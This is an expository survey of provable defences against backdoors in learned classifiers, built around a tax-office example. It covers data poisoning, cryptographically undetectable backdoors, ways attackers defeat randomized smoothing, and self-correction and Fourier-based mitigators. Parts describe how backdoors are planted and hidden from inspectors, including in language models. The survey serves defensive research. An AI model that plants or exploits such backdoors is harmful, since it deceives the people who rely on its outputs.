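# Provable and efficient defences against backdoors in learned classifiers

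## Backdoors, poisoned data and what a provable defence promises

A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model so that it gives prearranged answers on certain inputs known to the attacker. The model is still accurate on average, so people who test it on ordinary cases see good results. Researchers first built backdoors into image classifiers and have since built them into spam filters, malware detectors and large language models.

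Most defences are empirical. They stop the attacks their designers tried but may fail against new ones. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that widely used learning algorithms lack the security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, so engineers tend to adopt mitigations because they appear to work. A smaller body of research proves that if the data meet certain conditions, no attacker of a given kind can succeed. Such a guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only when the data meet those conditions.

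### A tax office buys a model

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a story about the US Internal Revenue Service, which wants software to screen tax filings. A human auditor reads every filing the software flags, and the agency approves the rest unread. The agency has no machine-learning staff, so it buys the model from a company, Eve. The model is right 90% of the time on filings from randomly chosen taxpayers, but it also passes anything sent in by people on Eve's secret list. In a variant, Eve sells this favour. Every fraudulent filing can be made to pass with a tiny edit, perhaps changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", but only the holder of a secret key can work out which edit.

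A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, here a filing with the taxpayer's dossier, and returns a label from a fixed set, here "fraud" or "honest". The population distribution, D, is the true joint distribution of inputs and labels: pick a taxpayer at random, and D gives both the filing and the truth about it. The loss of f is the probability of a mistake on such a draw,

L(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

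A model that is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.1. When the label is a number, such as the tax owed, theorists instead use the average squared error or the probability that the prediction is off by more than a tolerance δ.

Accuracy tests miss the list because it covers so few filings. Suppose, for illustration, that Eve favours 1,000 people among 100 million filers. They account for one filing in 100,000, so favouring them changes the loss by at most 0.00001. An office that audits 10,000 random filings has about one chance in ten of including anyone on the list. Even if it did, a wrong "honest" on that filing would appear alongside roughly 1,000 ordinary mistakes.

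A trigger is an input that activates the backdoor, or the feature of that input that does so. The trigger rule is the function that decides which inputs are triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls this function the verifier and writes V(x) = 1 when x is a trigger. V looks up a name in the secret list example and checks an edit against a key in the address trick. Blocking one doctored address does little for a defender, because Eve can produce another.

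*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger and produces a malicious output with it. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor more broadly, as any procedure that adversarially picks one of the many functions with loss below a given level ε₀. This definition does not mention triggers, and it gives the attacker a lot of freedom. If the office accepts any model with a loss of at most 0.1, Eve can choose where all of the 10% of errors fall.

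### Poisoned examples and poisoned models

In data poisoning, the attacker plants or alters training examples without touching the model, and an honest engineer then trains on them. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, gives the example of a spam filter. The attacker adds a mark that nobody will notice, such as an invisible pixel or an odd character, to ordinary spam and labels these messages "not spam". The filter learns to associate the mark with that label, so it lets marked spam through but otherwise works as before. The mark must not change what the correct label is, since spam with an odd character in it is still spam. Manoj also proves that, for some classes of model with more capacity than the task needs, the attack can work even when the poisoned share of the training set is vanishingly small, provided the number of poisoned examples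 is large enough.

An attack that uses mislabelled examples like these is called a dirty-label attack. Against the tax office, the attacker would slip old fraudulent filings with a peculiar address format into the archive, each labelled "honest". In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example keeps its correct label, so a person who inspects the training data finds nothing inconsistent.

Eve has far more power than that because it hands over a finished model. It can poison data, interfere with the training code or write the parameters directly. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) adds that someone between the developer and the customer can change the parameters while the model is being distributed. Kaneko lists the routes by which a trigger rule might enter a model: the labels of poisoned data, training inputs tuned to the rule, the randomness of training, the weights,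 a secret supplied when the model is used, and a call to an outside service. An attacker who controls only the labels is provably weaker than one who writes the weights.

A defence that assumes nothing about how the model was produced works against both kinds of attacker. The theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues cover every function whose loss is at most ε₀. This includes both a network that an honest engineer trained on poisoned data and Eve's product, provided they are accurate enough. The office can check the accuracy itself using on the order of 1/ε₀² fresh labelled filings.

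The theorem protects the office only if the attacker has not tampered with those fresh filings, because the threat model lets the attacker control the suspect model but not D. An office that draws its test cases from the same archive the attacker tampered with loses that protection. A proof that a training method tolerates, say, 500 altered examples also gives no protection against a vendor who never used the method.

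### What the defender can see and ask

With black-box access, the defender can query the model on chosen inputs and see its outputs. With white-box access, the defender also has the code and weights. If Eve runs the screening model as a web service, the tax office has black-box access; if she delivers the files, it has white-box access. NIST uses the same terms for what an *attacker* knows, which causes some confusion. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) defines them from the defender's side, and in its strict black-box setting the defender also has no clean data. Goldwasser and colleagues' defences all treat the model as a black box, but some also use labelled samples from the population.

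A defender with full access to a model can ignore its weights and only query it. So a defence that needs only queries also works with full access, and a proof that full access is not enough also applies to a black-box defender, who can only query the model.

A learner can get data in two ways. A random sample is a labelled case that the learner did not choose, such as one of last year's filings with the auditor's verdict. A chosen query, or "membership query", gives the learner the label for an input it made up. Whether learning is feasible can depend on which kind of data is available. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give the example of decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes/no tests, in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. When all inputs are equally likely, a known algorithm learns trees of moderate size efficiently from chosen queries. As far as Christiano,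 Hilton and colleagues knew, it was an open question whether random samples alone suffice.

The tax office can invent a filing and run Eve's model on it, but it can't check whether the filing is really fraudulent, because nobody submitted it. A suspect model is therefore useful to a defender, even though an enemy may have built it, because it classifies inputs of the defender's choosing, mostly correctly.

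The remaining distinction is whether some rule in the class labels every example correctly. If a filing were fraudulent exactly when deductions exceed 40% of income, the class of rules "flag everything above some percentage" would contain a perfect one, and the problem would be realizable. In practice, two people can send in identical forms, one honest and one lying, and no function of the form is right about both. The problem is then non-realizable, or agnostic, and even the best rule in the class makes mistakes. Christiano and colleagues work in the realizable setting, as does Manoj. Goldwasser and colleagues allow noisy labels, but the labels must still lie close to some function in the class, and much of the later argument depends on how close they are.

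### Learnability, running time and negligible failure

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard definition of what it means to learn a class of functions. The learner receives an error tolerance ε, a failure tolerance δ, and random examples drawn from an unknown distribution and labelled by an unknown function f in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most an ε share of inputs, and this must hold for every f in the class and every distribution. For the tax office, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 would mean a rule that agrees with the true one on at least 99% of filings, with at most a 5% chance that an unlucky sample produces a less accurate rule.

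How many examples this takes depends on how rich the class is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis). This is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules "flag every filing with deductions above t" have VC dimension 1. Any single filing can be flagged or passed, depending on t, but with two filings, no choice of t flags the smaller deduction and passes the larger one. The rules "pass the people on a list of at most k names and flag everyone else" have VC dimension k, because any k people can receive any combination of verdicts, but k + 1 people cannot all pass. The VC dimension is therefore large when the class allows long secret lists.

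Kaneko explains that in the realizable case, on the order of (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough to learn a class of VC dimension d, and that for some distributions every learner needs at least on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Christiano and colleagues found that the VC dimension also determines how well a defender with unlimited computing time can spot a trigger.

Unlimited computing time is a strong assumption. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a form with n = 100 yes/no boxes, n³ steps is a million. Trying every way to fill in the form takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, about 10³⁰, and each further box doubles that number. Theorists call all polynomial-time algorithms efficient, although one that takes n²⁰ steps can be too slow to use. A class can have a modest VC dimension, so that a small sample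 contains all the information a learner needs, and still have no known efficient way of extracting it. Cryptography depends on such gaps, and so do several of the attacks that no efficient defender can beat.

The last two terms also come from cryptography. The defender sets a security parameter, s, and a larger s means more work and a smaller chance of failure. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in s. A failure chance of 2⁻ˢ is negligible and is already about one in a trillion at s = 40, whereas 1/s² is not negligible and only falls to one in a million at s = 1,000. Defences often make the failure chance negligible by running a randomised procedure s times and taking the majority answer or the median, because the chance that more than half the runs go wrong falls exponentially with s.

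### Three moments to act

Surveys group defences by when the defender steps in, but they divide the stages differently. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes five stages. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, separates measures before, during and after training, and treats whether a defence must keep pace with the running system as a separate question. The coarser division in *MM-BD* (2022), into training, post-training and inference, fits the theory best because the defender has different things to work with at each stage.

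A defender who trains the model has the examples and controls the algorithm, so they can remove suspicious examples or train in a way that prevents any small group of examples from significantly changing the model. A tax office can do this if it builds its own model from an archive of uncertain origin, but not if it buys the model from Eve.

A defender who has received a model can work only with that model and perhaps a small clean dataset. Much empirical work at this stage tries to detect whether the model has a backdoor, and then to remove it by pruning or retraining. The provable alternative, global mitigation, turns the suspect model into a complete clean model without first deciding whether it has a backdoor.

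When a filing arrives, the defender has the model and that one input to examine. They can try to tell whether the filing is a trigger, as Christiano and colleagues do, or compute a clean answer for that filing alone, which is local mitigation. Christiano and colleagues chose to defend at this stage because cryptographic tools can make a backdoor undetectable to a defender who must judge the model without an input. The drawback is that the defence must run again for every filing during the tax season, as fast as the office needs.

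### Three questions for every result

Goldwasser and colleagues' only security assumption is about the population distribution. The true labels must lie close to a function of a known simple type, such as a linear function or a polynomial of low degree. In a few cases a defender can test this with samples, but in general the defender has to take it on trust, and if it is false the guarantee does not hold. Their theorems also assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a known domain, which is not true of tax filings. The suspect model must also already be accurate. The defender can check this, but the required accuracy may be very high. For one class of functions on n bits, the model's loss must be of order 1/n², so Eve's 90% accuracy is far too low for a form with a hundred boxes.

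A defender with enough labelled data and computing power can always defeat Eve by deleting the model and training another. A defence is therefore useful only if it needs fewer labelled samples than retraining, less running time, or both. Learning a linear function of n variables from scratch takes a number of samples proportional to n. The simplest local mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues uses no samples, and the number of queries it makes to the suspect model does not grow with n.

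Average accuracy gives no protection on an input the attacker chose, as the secret list shows, and the main theories offer quite different guarantees for this case. In Goldwasser and colleagues' theory, the attacker chooses the input but not the population. Their local defences guarantee that the answer on every filing, including the one from Eve's favourite client, will be close to that of a clean reference model, though that model can itself be wrong about the client. In Christiano and colleagues' theory, the attacker chooses the population, but the trigger is drawn from it at random, so Eve needs a method of planting backdoors that would work for a typical taxpayer picked by lot. They adopt this rule because an attacker who could also pick the trigger would find it too easy to insert a backdoor that no defender can detect. Their guarantee is less reassuring to an office that worries about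 one named person.

### Proofs, lower bounds, certificates and experiments

A proof that a defence works covers every attacker within its threat model, but gives no guarantee for data outside its assumptions. Most such proofs are asymptotic: they describe how the resources a defence needs and its chance of failure scale as n or s grows. The constants are often unspecified, so a reader usually cannot work out how many queries a particular model would need.

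A lower bound, by contrast, proves that no defender can do better than a stated limit. Some lower bounds are unconditional, like the minimum number of examples for PAC learning. Others depend on cryptographic assumptions that are widely believed but unproved. Under such assumptions, Christiano and colleagues show that no efficient defender can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes deliberately scrambled programs. Both kinds of lower bound are usually worst-case results. They show that the class contains some functions that no defender can protect, but not whether the networks people actually train are among them.

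Certificates are narrower and more concrete. A certificate is a proof, computed for one test input, that poisoning up to a stated number of examples would not have changed the prediction. It applies to a real model and a real dataset, but its weakness is that it doesn't cover an attacker who alters more examples than that.

A single experiment can show that an attack works or that a defence fails. Experiments are much weaker evidence that a defence is safe, because a real attacker may use a method that nobody tested. They can also be used to test a theorem's claim and its assumptions. Kaneko proves that a defender with as many labelled trigger observations as the attacker used can reconstruct any rule that poisoning installs through labels, and then tests the claim on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The proof assumes that the defender already has the labelled observations.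 In one of the experiments, the labels came from an existing trigger-finding method instead, and the defender needed more samples. The excess grew as the trigger rule became more complex.

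## What it means to remove a backdoor without detecting it

An inspector hired to check Eve's model before the tax office accepts it could miss a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no inspector with realistic computing power can detect some backdoors, as long as standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

An honest procedure trains on the data and returns a classifier. A malicious procedure returns a classifier and a secret key, and anyone with the key can turn any input into a nearby one that gets the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the two procedures' classifiers apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

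If the inspector can only query the model, an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure. Without the backdoor's key, the inspector can't find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them.

If the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the 2022 theorem covers only two kinds of network, each with one hidden layer. To prove it, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also needed stronger assumptions about how hard it is to solve lattice problems and to find a cluster hidden in a random graph. In both cases the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a client who audited the data and the code would find nothing wrong.

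Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently outdo the person who has it. Their own backdoor works in networks of any depth, but the first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs to m numbers, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. It is also a different kind of backdoor, since the key lets its holder find a distant input with almost the same output. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n) in detecting it, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is around 1% when n is 10,000 times m, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

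A clean inspection report therefore gives the tax office no evidence that a classifier is safe against a capable attacker. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to assume the risk of a backdoor. The result also undermines certificates of robustness. Even if some training method guaranteed classifiers that no small edit could fool, an attacker could produce a classifier that a small edit fools on every input, and no efficient test would tell the two apart.

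The theorem doesn't rule out a treatment that the defender applies to every model, clean or not. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to hand washing, an analogy they borrow from Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem. People can't see germs on their hands, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

The 2022 paper considers several treatments of this sort. Eve could supply a cryptographic proof that she ran the prescribed training algorithm. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, and it only helps a client who knows which algorithm to prescribe. Alam and Saalmann (2026) point out in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes, that it gives no protection against poisoned data either. The office could instead train the model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. But Eve can rewrite any network with one extra layer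 so that it computes the same function and no amount of further gradient descent changes it. The last treatment is to add random noise to the input.

### Why averaging over nearby inputs fails

Randomized smoothing replaces the model's answer on x with the answer it gives most often in the area around x. For a model M, the smoothed model is

A(x) = the label y with the largest Pr[M(x + noise) = y],

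where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let p be the probability of the winning label. A 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, which Alam and Saalmann present, shows that A gives the same label everywhere within a distance

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. With p = 0.6 it falls to 0.13. An edit smaller than R can't change the answer.

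Smoothing looks promising because its guarantee holds for any model M, including a malicious one. But the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's edits to the input are. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the noise level σ can build a backdoor that responds only to larger edits, and can use error-correcting codes to make the trigger survive the noise. Raising σ in response makes the smoothed model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

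Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues observe that an attacker who targets one particular input x* can defeat smoothing even more easily, by corrupting the model at every point near x*. Smoothing relies on the model being right at most of those points. The attack hardly changes average accuracy, because in many dimensions a neighbourhood is a tiny part of the input space.

Suppose a filing consists of 100 numbers and filings are spread evenly over a ball of radius 1, with Eve's client at the centre. Eve makes the model output "honest" everywhere within 0.5 of the client. That region makes up 0.5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, of the ball, so the loss rises by at most that much. The office then smooths the model with σ = 0.04. The noise moves the filing by about 0.4 and almost never by more than 0.5, so nearly every noisy copy lands in the region Eve controls. The smoothed model outputs "honest" with p close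 to 1, and the formula gives a certified radius of more than 0.1. The certificate is valid, but it only guarantees that the output stays the same within that radius, and here that output is the one Eve chose.

More noise doesn't help much, because Eve can enlarge her region to a radius of 0.95 and still control only 0.6% of the ball. That is well below the 10% error rate that an office satisfied with 90% accuracy would accept. Eve doesn't have to build the model herself either, since an attacker can defeat smoothing by poisoning an honest trainer's data.

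### Querying at random points

Smoothing fails because the attacker knows where the defender will query. A better defence would query the model at points the attacker can't predict and work out the answer for x* from the results. This is possible when the correct answers have random self-reducibility, meaning that the answer on any one input can be computed from the answers on random inputs.

The idea comes from cryptography, where Goldwasser and Micali introduced it in the 1980s to show that certain encryption schemes are hard to break on average if the underlying problem is hard in the worst case. As *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) recounts, Blum and colleagues then used it to build self-correctors, which take a program that is right on most inputs and, only by querying the original program, compute the right answer on every input with high probability.

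Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues illustrate this with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered independently at random. To add x and y, the corrected program C picks a random number u and computes

C(x, +, y) = P( P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u) ).

It adds u to one number, subtracts u from the other, and adds the results, so u cancels. *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026), the slides for the same MIT lecture, uses the sum 595 + 1,431. With u = 8,000 and arithmetic modulo 10,000, the steps are 595 + 8,000 = 8,595, then 1,431 − 8,000 = 3,431, and then 8,595 + 3,431 = 2,026.

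Each of the three calls to P is wrong about 15% of the time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one call is wrong is no more than the sum of the separate chances, which is 45%. C is therefore right at least 55% of the time, even if P always gets 595 + 1431 wrong. The defender repeats the calculation with a fresh u each time and takes the most common answer. At 55% per attempt, 1,001 attempts produce a wrong majority less than once in a thousand. After s attempts the chance of error is e^(−Ω(s)) + e^(−Ω(n)), where Ω(s) means "at least a constant times s". The second term covers the unlucky case in which P's errors are concentrated among the inputs that C uses, where repetition can't help.

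The assumption that errors fall at random is important because Eve chooses where to put hers. She could make P return a sum that is one too high whenever the first number is 595. This would affect only one pair in 10,000, but because u hides only the second argument, the call P(595, +, u) would be wrong for every u, and so would C on every attempt.

A defence against backdoors has to randomise the entire query. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function h(x) = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ modulo some number, with coefficients the defender doesn't know, and Eve's model gets 15% of inputs wrong. To evaluate h at an input x*, the defender draws a uniformly random input u, queries the model on u and on x* − u, and adds the two answers. Since h(u) + h(x* − u) = h(x*), the sum is right whenever both answers are. Each query on its own is uniformly distributed over all inputs, whatever x* is, so the model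 answers it wrongly 15% of the time, wherever Eve puts the errors. The sum is therefore wrong at most 30% of the time, and the defender can make an error unlikely by repeating the procedure with fresh choices of u and taking the most common result. Eve gains nothing by corrupting the inputs near x*, because the defender almost never queries there.

This argument requires the model to be a fixed function. The calculation would no longer apply if Eve ran the model as a web service and changed its answers in response to earlier queries.

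### The definition of secure mitigation

In the linear example, the defender recovers the correct answer exactly. Real labels are noisier, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues needed a definition of success that still made sense with noise. They published it in June 2025 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

A mitigator M is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that can query the suspect model f and draw labelled samples from the population distribution D. It takes two forms:

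- A global mitigator computes g ← M(1ⁿ, 1ˢ). Its output g is a whole classifier.
- A local mitigator computes y* ← M(x*, 1ⁿ, 1ˢ). Its output y* is a label for the single input x*.

The notation 1ˢ means a string of s ones, a conventional way to indicate that the running time may grow polynomially with s. A global mitigator draws its randomness once and returns one fixed function. A local mitigator draws new randomness for every input, so it could give slightly different answers if the office submitted the same filing twice. Vafa calls the global form "offline" and the local form "online", and uses "local" for methods such as smoothing that query near the input.

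M is a secure mitigator for a family of population distributions if there is a negligible function μ such that, for every input size n and every D in the family, there is a canonical distribution G* over clean models such that, for every s and every f with loss at most ε₀:

1. Security: the mitigator's output distribution G satisfies λ(G, G*) ≤ μ(s), where λ measures how different two distributions are.
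2. Accuracy: the mitigated model has a loss of ε₁ or more with probability at most μ(s).

G* comes after D but before f in the definition, so it can depend on D but not on f, and one canonical distribution has to serve for every sufficiently accurate model that Eve might supply. If G* came after f, the definition would be worthless, because a "mitigator" that returned Eve's model unchanged would satisfy it, with her model as its own canonical version (as long as ε₁ is a little larger than ε₀).

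Suppose f₁ and f₂ are any two models that meet the accuracy requirement, one honest and one malicious. If the clauses are in the right order and λ is a true distance, both outputs are within μ(s) of G*, so they are within 2μ(s) of each other. Eve could choose from many accurate functions, but her choice has almost no effect on what the office ends up using.

Alam and Saalmann express the same idea using a simulator, a standard device in cryptography. There must be a procedure that has access only to D, not to the suspect model, and gives answers distributed almost exactly like the mitigator's. Anything Eve could achieve through the mitigator would then also happen without her. The canonical distribution has to exist, but it doesn't have to be efficiently computable. If the office could compute it efficiently, it wouldn't need Eve's model.

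Retraining from clean samples also satisfies both conditions, so Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues separately require mitigation to be significantly more efficient than retraining. The lecture notes include this requirement in the definition.

### Two measures of sameness

The strength of the guarantee depends on λ. The stricter choice is total variation distance,

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

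If this distance is 10⁻¹², then the probability of any event, including "Eve's client gets through", differs by at most 10⁻¹² between the two distributions. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a global mitigator that rebuilds the classifier from its large Fourier coefficients.

Their local mitigators, which query the model along random lines through x*, predict real numbers and meet a weaker standard called cutoff-loss security. Here the canonical model is a single function g*, and for every input x*,

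Pr[ |y* − g*(x*)| ≥ δ₁ ] ≤ μ(s).

The accuracy requirement changes in the same way, so the suspect model must be within a smaller tolerance δ₀ of the label on all but an ε share of inputs. If the model predicts tax owed and δ₁ is $100, the office gets a figure within $100 of the canonical one, even for an input Eve picked.

Eve may still control where the answer falls within that window. In the basic linear mitigator she can choose the exact point, so her client's figure could always come out $99 too low. That is tolerable if the office only wants an estimate, but less so if it audits everyone above a threshold, because a client whose canonical figure is $50 over the threshold could always end up below it.

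The office can limit this control by rounding its answers randomly, which makes them less accurate. It picks a grid spacing of β·δ₁, adds a random offset to the answer and rounds down to the grid. Two answers less than δ₁ apart round to different values only if a grid line falls between them, which happens with probability at most 1/β. With β = 10 and a window of $100, the grid spacing is $1,000. Eve can then change the probability of any outcome by at most about ten percentage points, and the tolerated error grows to $1,100. Goldwasser and colleagues call this weak security, because 1/β is not negligible and shrinks only as the answers get coarser.

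### One condition to check and one to assume

The office can check one of the guarantee's two preconditions, the suspect model's accuracy, on fresh labelled filings. The number of filings needed scales as 1/ε₀² because the estimate's error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size. For ε₀ = 0.1, about a thousand filings are enough to estimate the loss to within 0.05 with 99% confidence.

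Goldwasser and colleagues describe this check as efficient and easy, which is fair when ε₀ is a modest constant. But for the class of functions that requires a loss of order 1/n², a form with 100 boxes would need a loss of around 1/10,000, and the same formula then gives a requirement on the order of 100 million filings. A test that only has to distinguish a loss of ε₀ from one twice as large needs on the order of 1/ε₀ filings, or about 10,000, ignoring constants. Either way, a mitigator that otherwise uses no samples still needs some for this check.

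The office generally has to assume the other precondition, that D has the required form. Goldwasser and colleagues mention two partial ways to test this. Kong and Valiant (2018) give a method for checking closeness to a linear function under certain conditions. For some global mitigators, it might also be possible to prove that an accurate output implies a suitable D.

Without such a proof, a good test score for the mitigated model gives the office little evidence that the backdoor is gone. The score only measures average accuracy, which was also good in Eve's original model. A bad score would still show that something was wrong with the assumptions.

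### Canonical answers and true answers

Christiano and colleagues' defender has to know the true function's value on a randomly chosen input. With non-realizable labels, the class may contain no such function, so it isn't clear what "restoring the correct model" would mean. The canonical definition avoids this problem by measuring loss against labels drawn from D, however noisy, and requiring only that the output be close to something that D alone determines. For the polynomial mitigator, the canonical function is a polynomial that fits the population well.

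The definition makes sense for non-realizable labels, but a particular mitigator may tolerate very few of them. If 5% of binary labels are flipped at random, no model can have a loss below 5%, so a mitigator that requires ε₀ = 0.01 will never receive a model it can work with.

Removing a backdoor without detecting it doesn't guarantee the true label on the attacker's input, and in some cases no defender could guarantee that. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with two polynomials on a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. In the simplest version, one is zero everywhere and the other is 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre. They differ by 1 at the centre, but when n is large, nearly all of the ball's volume is close to its surface, where the second polynomial is also almost zero. With n = 10,000, the two differ by less than 0.01 on all but about 10⁻²² of the volume. A model that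 always answers zero is therefore accurate to within 0.01 almost everywhere, whichever polynomial is the true one. A defender who only queries this model gets only zeros in both cases, so must give the same answer at the centre, and that answer is off by at least 0.5 in one of them. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, a slightly more elaborate argument shows that the problem remains even if the defender has random labelled samples.

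The canonical model also makes ordinary mistakes, and an attacker can look for them. A tax evader could keep adjusting a filing until the mitigated model accepted it, just as he could with a model the office had trained itself. Mitigation removes the advantage an attacker gets from having built the model, but it doesn't make the model robust against people who search for its mistakes.

The formal definition also has a loophole. Suppose Eve also writes the mitigator, and it ignores f, trains an accurate model from fresh samples and then adds her secret list of favoured clients. Its output doesn't depend on f and is accurate on average, so it satisfies both conditions, with the favouritism built into G*. Goldwasser and colleagues address this outside the formal definition by saying that the defender chooses the canonical distribution and must regard it as benign, for example because an honest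 training algorithm would produce it. The office therefore has to trust the mitigator. This requires less trust than relying on Eve's model, because Goldwasser and colleagues' mitigators are short published algorithms that an outsider can read and check.

They defend this style of guarantee by comparing it with differential privacy, a standard method for publishing statistics about personal data. A differentially private procedure adds randomness so that its output is distributed almost identically whether or not a particular person's record is included, which gives that person little reason to worry about taking part. Similarly, the office has little reason to worry about Eve if its final model would have been almost the same without her interference.

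Differential privacy measures how close two distributions P and Q are by the largest value of ln(P(A)/Q(A)) over all events A. If that value is capped at 1, an event with a probability of 10% under Q could have a probability of up to 27% under P. Goldwasser and colleagues rank this guarantee as weaker than the negligible total variation distance of their global mitigator and stronger than the cutoff-loss security of their local mitigators.

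Differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one person's record, while secure mitigation compares any two sufficiently accurate models, even if they disagree on many inputs. The added randomness is enough to ensure that differential privacy holds for every possible dataset, whereas secure mitigation holds only for the assumed family of population distributions.

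## Global mitigation: rebuilding a whole classifier from its large Fourier coefficients

A backdoor that affects few filings can reverse a model's answer on a chosen one, but it can barely change an average over all possible filings. Goldwasser and colleagues use this fact to build a global mitigator that meets the strict total variation standard. It applies to n-bit inputs, such as a tax form with n yes/no boxes, and to classifiers that a short list of such averages describes almost completely. The defender uses Eve's model to identify the averages on the list, then measures them again on clean data.

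### Writing a classifier as a sum of parities

Write each box on the form as +1 or −1, and write the verdict the same way, with +1 for "honest" and −1 for "fraud". For any set S of boxes, the parity function is

χ_S(x) = the product of x_i over all boxes i in S.

It equals +1 if an even number of the boxes in S hold −1, and −1 otherwise. The parity of the empty set is always 1. There are 2ⁿ sets of boxes and so 2ⁿ parities, and every function f on n bits has exactly one expression as a weighted sum of them:

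f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S)·χ_S(x).

The weight f̂(S), called the Fourier coefficient of f at S, is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs. If f only outputs ±1, the coefficient is the share of inputs on which f agrees with the parity χ_S minus the share on which they disagree, so a coefficient of 1/2 means they agree on 75% of inputs.

Suppose a filing is honest exactly when at least two of the first three boxes hold +1. This rule, the majority of three bits, has four non-zero coefficients, all of size 1/2:

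Maj(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For the boxes (+1, +1, −1), the terms are ½ + ½ − ½ + ½ = 1, which is the correct verdict.

Parseval's identity connects the coefficients with the size of the function:

average of f(x)² = Σ_S f̂(S)².

For a function that outputs ±1, the left side is 1, so the squared coefficients add up to 1. For the majority, this sum is 4 × ¼. The identity also applies to the difference between two functions f and h, so their average squared difference equals the sum of the squared differences between their coefficients. Two functions that agree almost everywhere therefore have almost the same coefficients.

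A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ, or τ-heavy, if each of its Fourier coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. By Parseval's identity, a τ-heavy function with outputs ±1 has at most 1/τ² non-zero coefficients. The majority of three bits is ½-heavy. The majority of five bits has coefficients of size 3/8 and 1/8, so its threshold is 1/8, and for seven bits the threshold is 1/16. As the number of bits grows, the smallest non-zero coefficients of a majority shrink exponentially. The class of τ-heavy functions therefore suits rules that depend on a few boxes better than rules that add up weak evidence from many.

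### The algorithm

The mitigator of Goldwasser and colleagues has three steps.

1. Run the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model f to get a list of sets. Except with negligible probability, the list contains every S with |f̂(S)| ≥ 2τ/3 and no S with |f̂(S)| < τ/2.
2. Keep the list and discard everything else learned about f, including the values of its coefficients.
3. Draw m clean labelled samples (xᵢ, yᵢ). For each listed S, take the average of χ_S(xᵢ)·yᵢ over the samples as the new coefficient, and output the sum of the listed parities with these new weights. If the labels are binary, output the sign of the sum.

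The first step looks impossible for a form with 100 boxes, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets to consider. Goldreich and Levin found a way around this in 1989, in work on one-way functions. Their algorithm sorts the sets into groups according to which of the first k boxes they contain, and it estimates the total squared weight of each group. For the group of sets that contain exactly the boxes A among the first k, it draws a random setting z for the last n − k boxes and two independent random settings u and u′ for the first k. It then queries the model on both combinations and computes

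f(u, z)·f(u′, z)·χ_A(u)·χ_A(u′).

The average of this product over many draws approaches the sum of f̂(S)² over the group. The algorithm starts with all the sets in one group, splits each group in two according to whether its sets contain the next box, and drops groups whose weight is too small to contain a large coefficient. The total weight is at most 1, so no more than 100 groups can have a weight of 0.01 or more at any stage. After n rounds each surviving group contains a single set.

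The office needs a model it can query for this search, because each pair consists of two filings that agree on the last n − k boxes. With 100 boxes and k = 10, two random filings from the archive agree on the last 90 boxes with probability 2⁻⁹⁰, so the office can't rely on the archive to supply these pairs.

Discarding the values in the second step is necessary for security. If the office copied coefficients from the suspect model, a coefficient of 0.499 would produce a different classifier from one of 0.5, so Eve's choice between them would affect the output. The list records only which sets are on it, and the new values come from the clean samples, which Eve must not control.

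### The guarantee

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version for numerical labels (Theorem 6.3) and use it to derive a version for binary labels (Corollary 6.5). Both require the inputs to be uniformly distributed over all 2ⁿ bit strings.

| | Theorem 6.3 | Corollary 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
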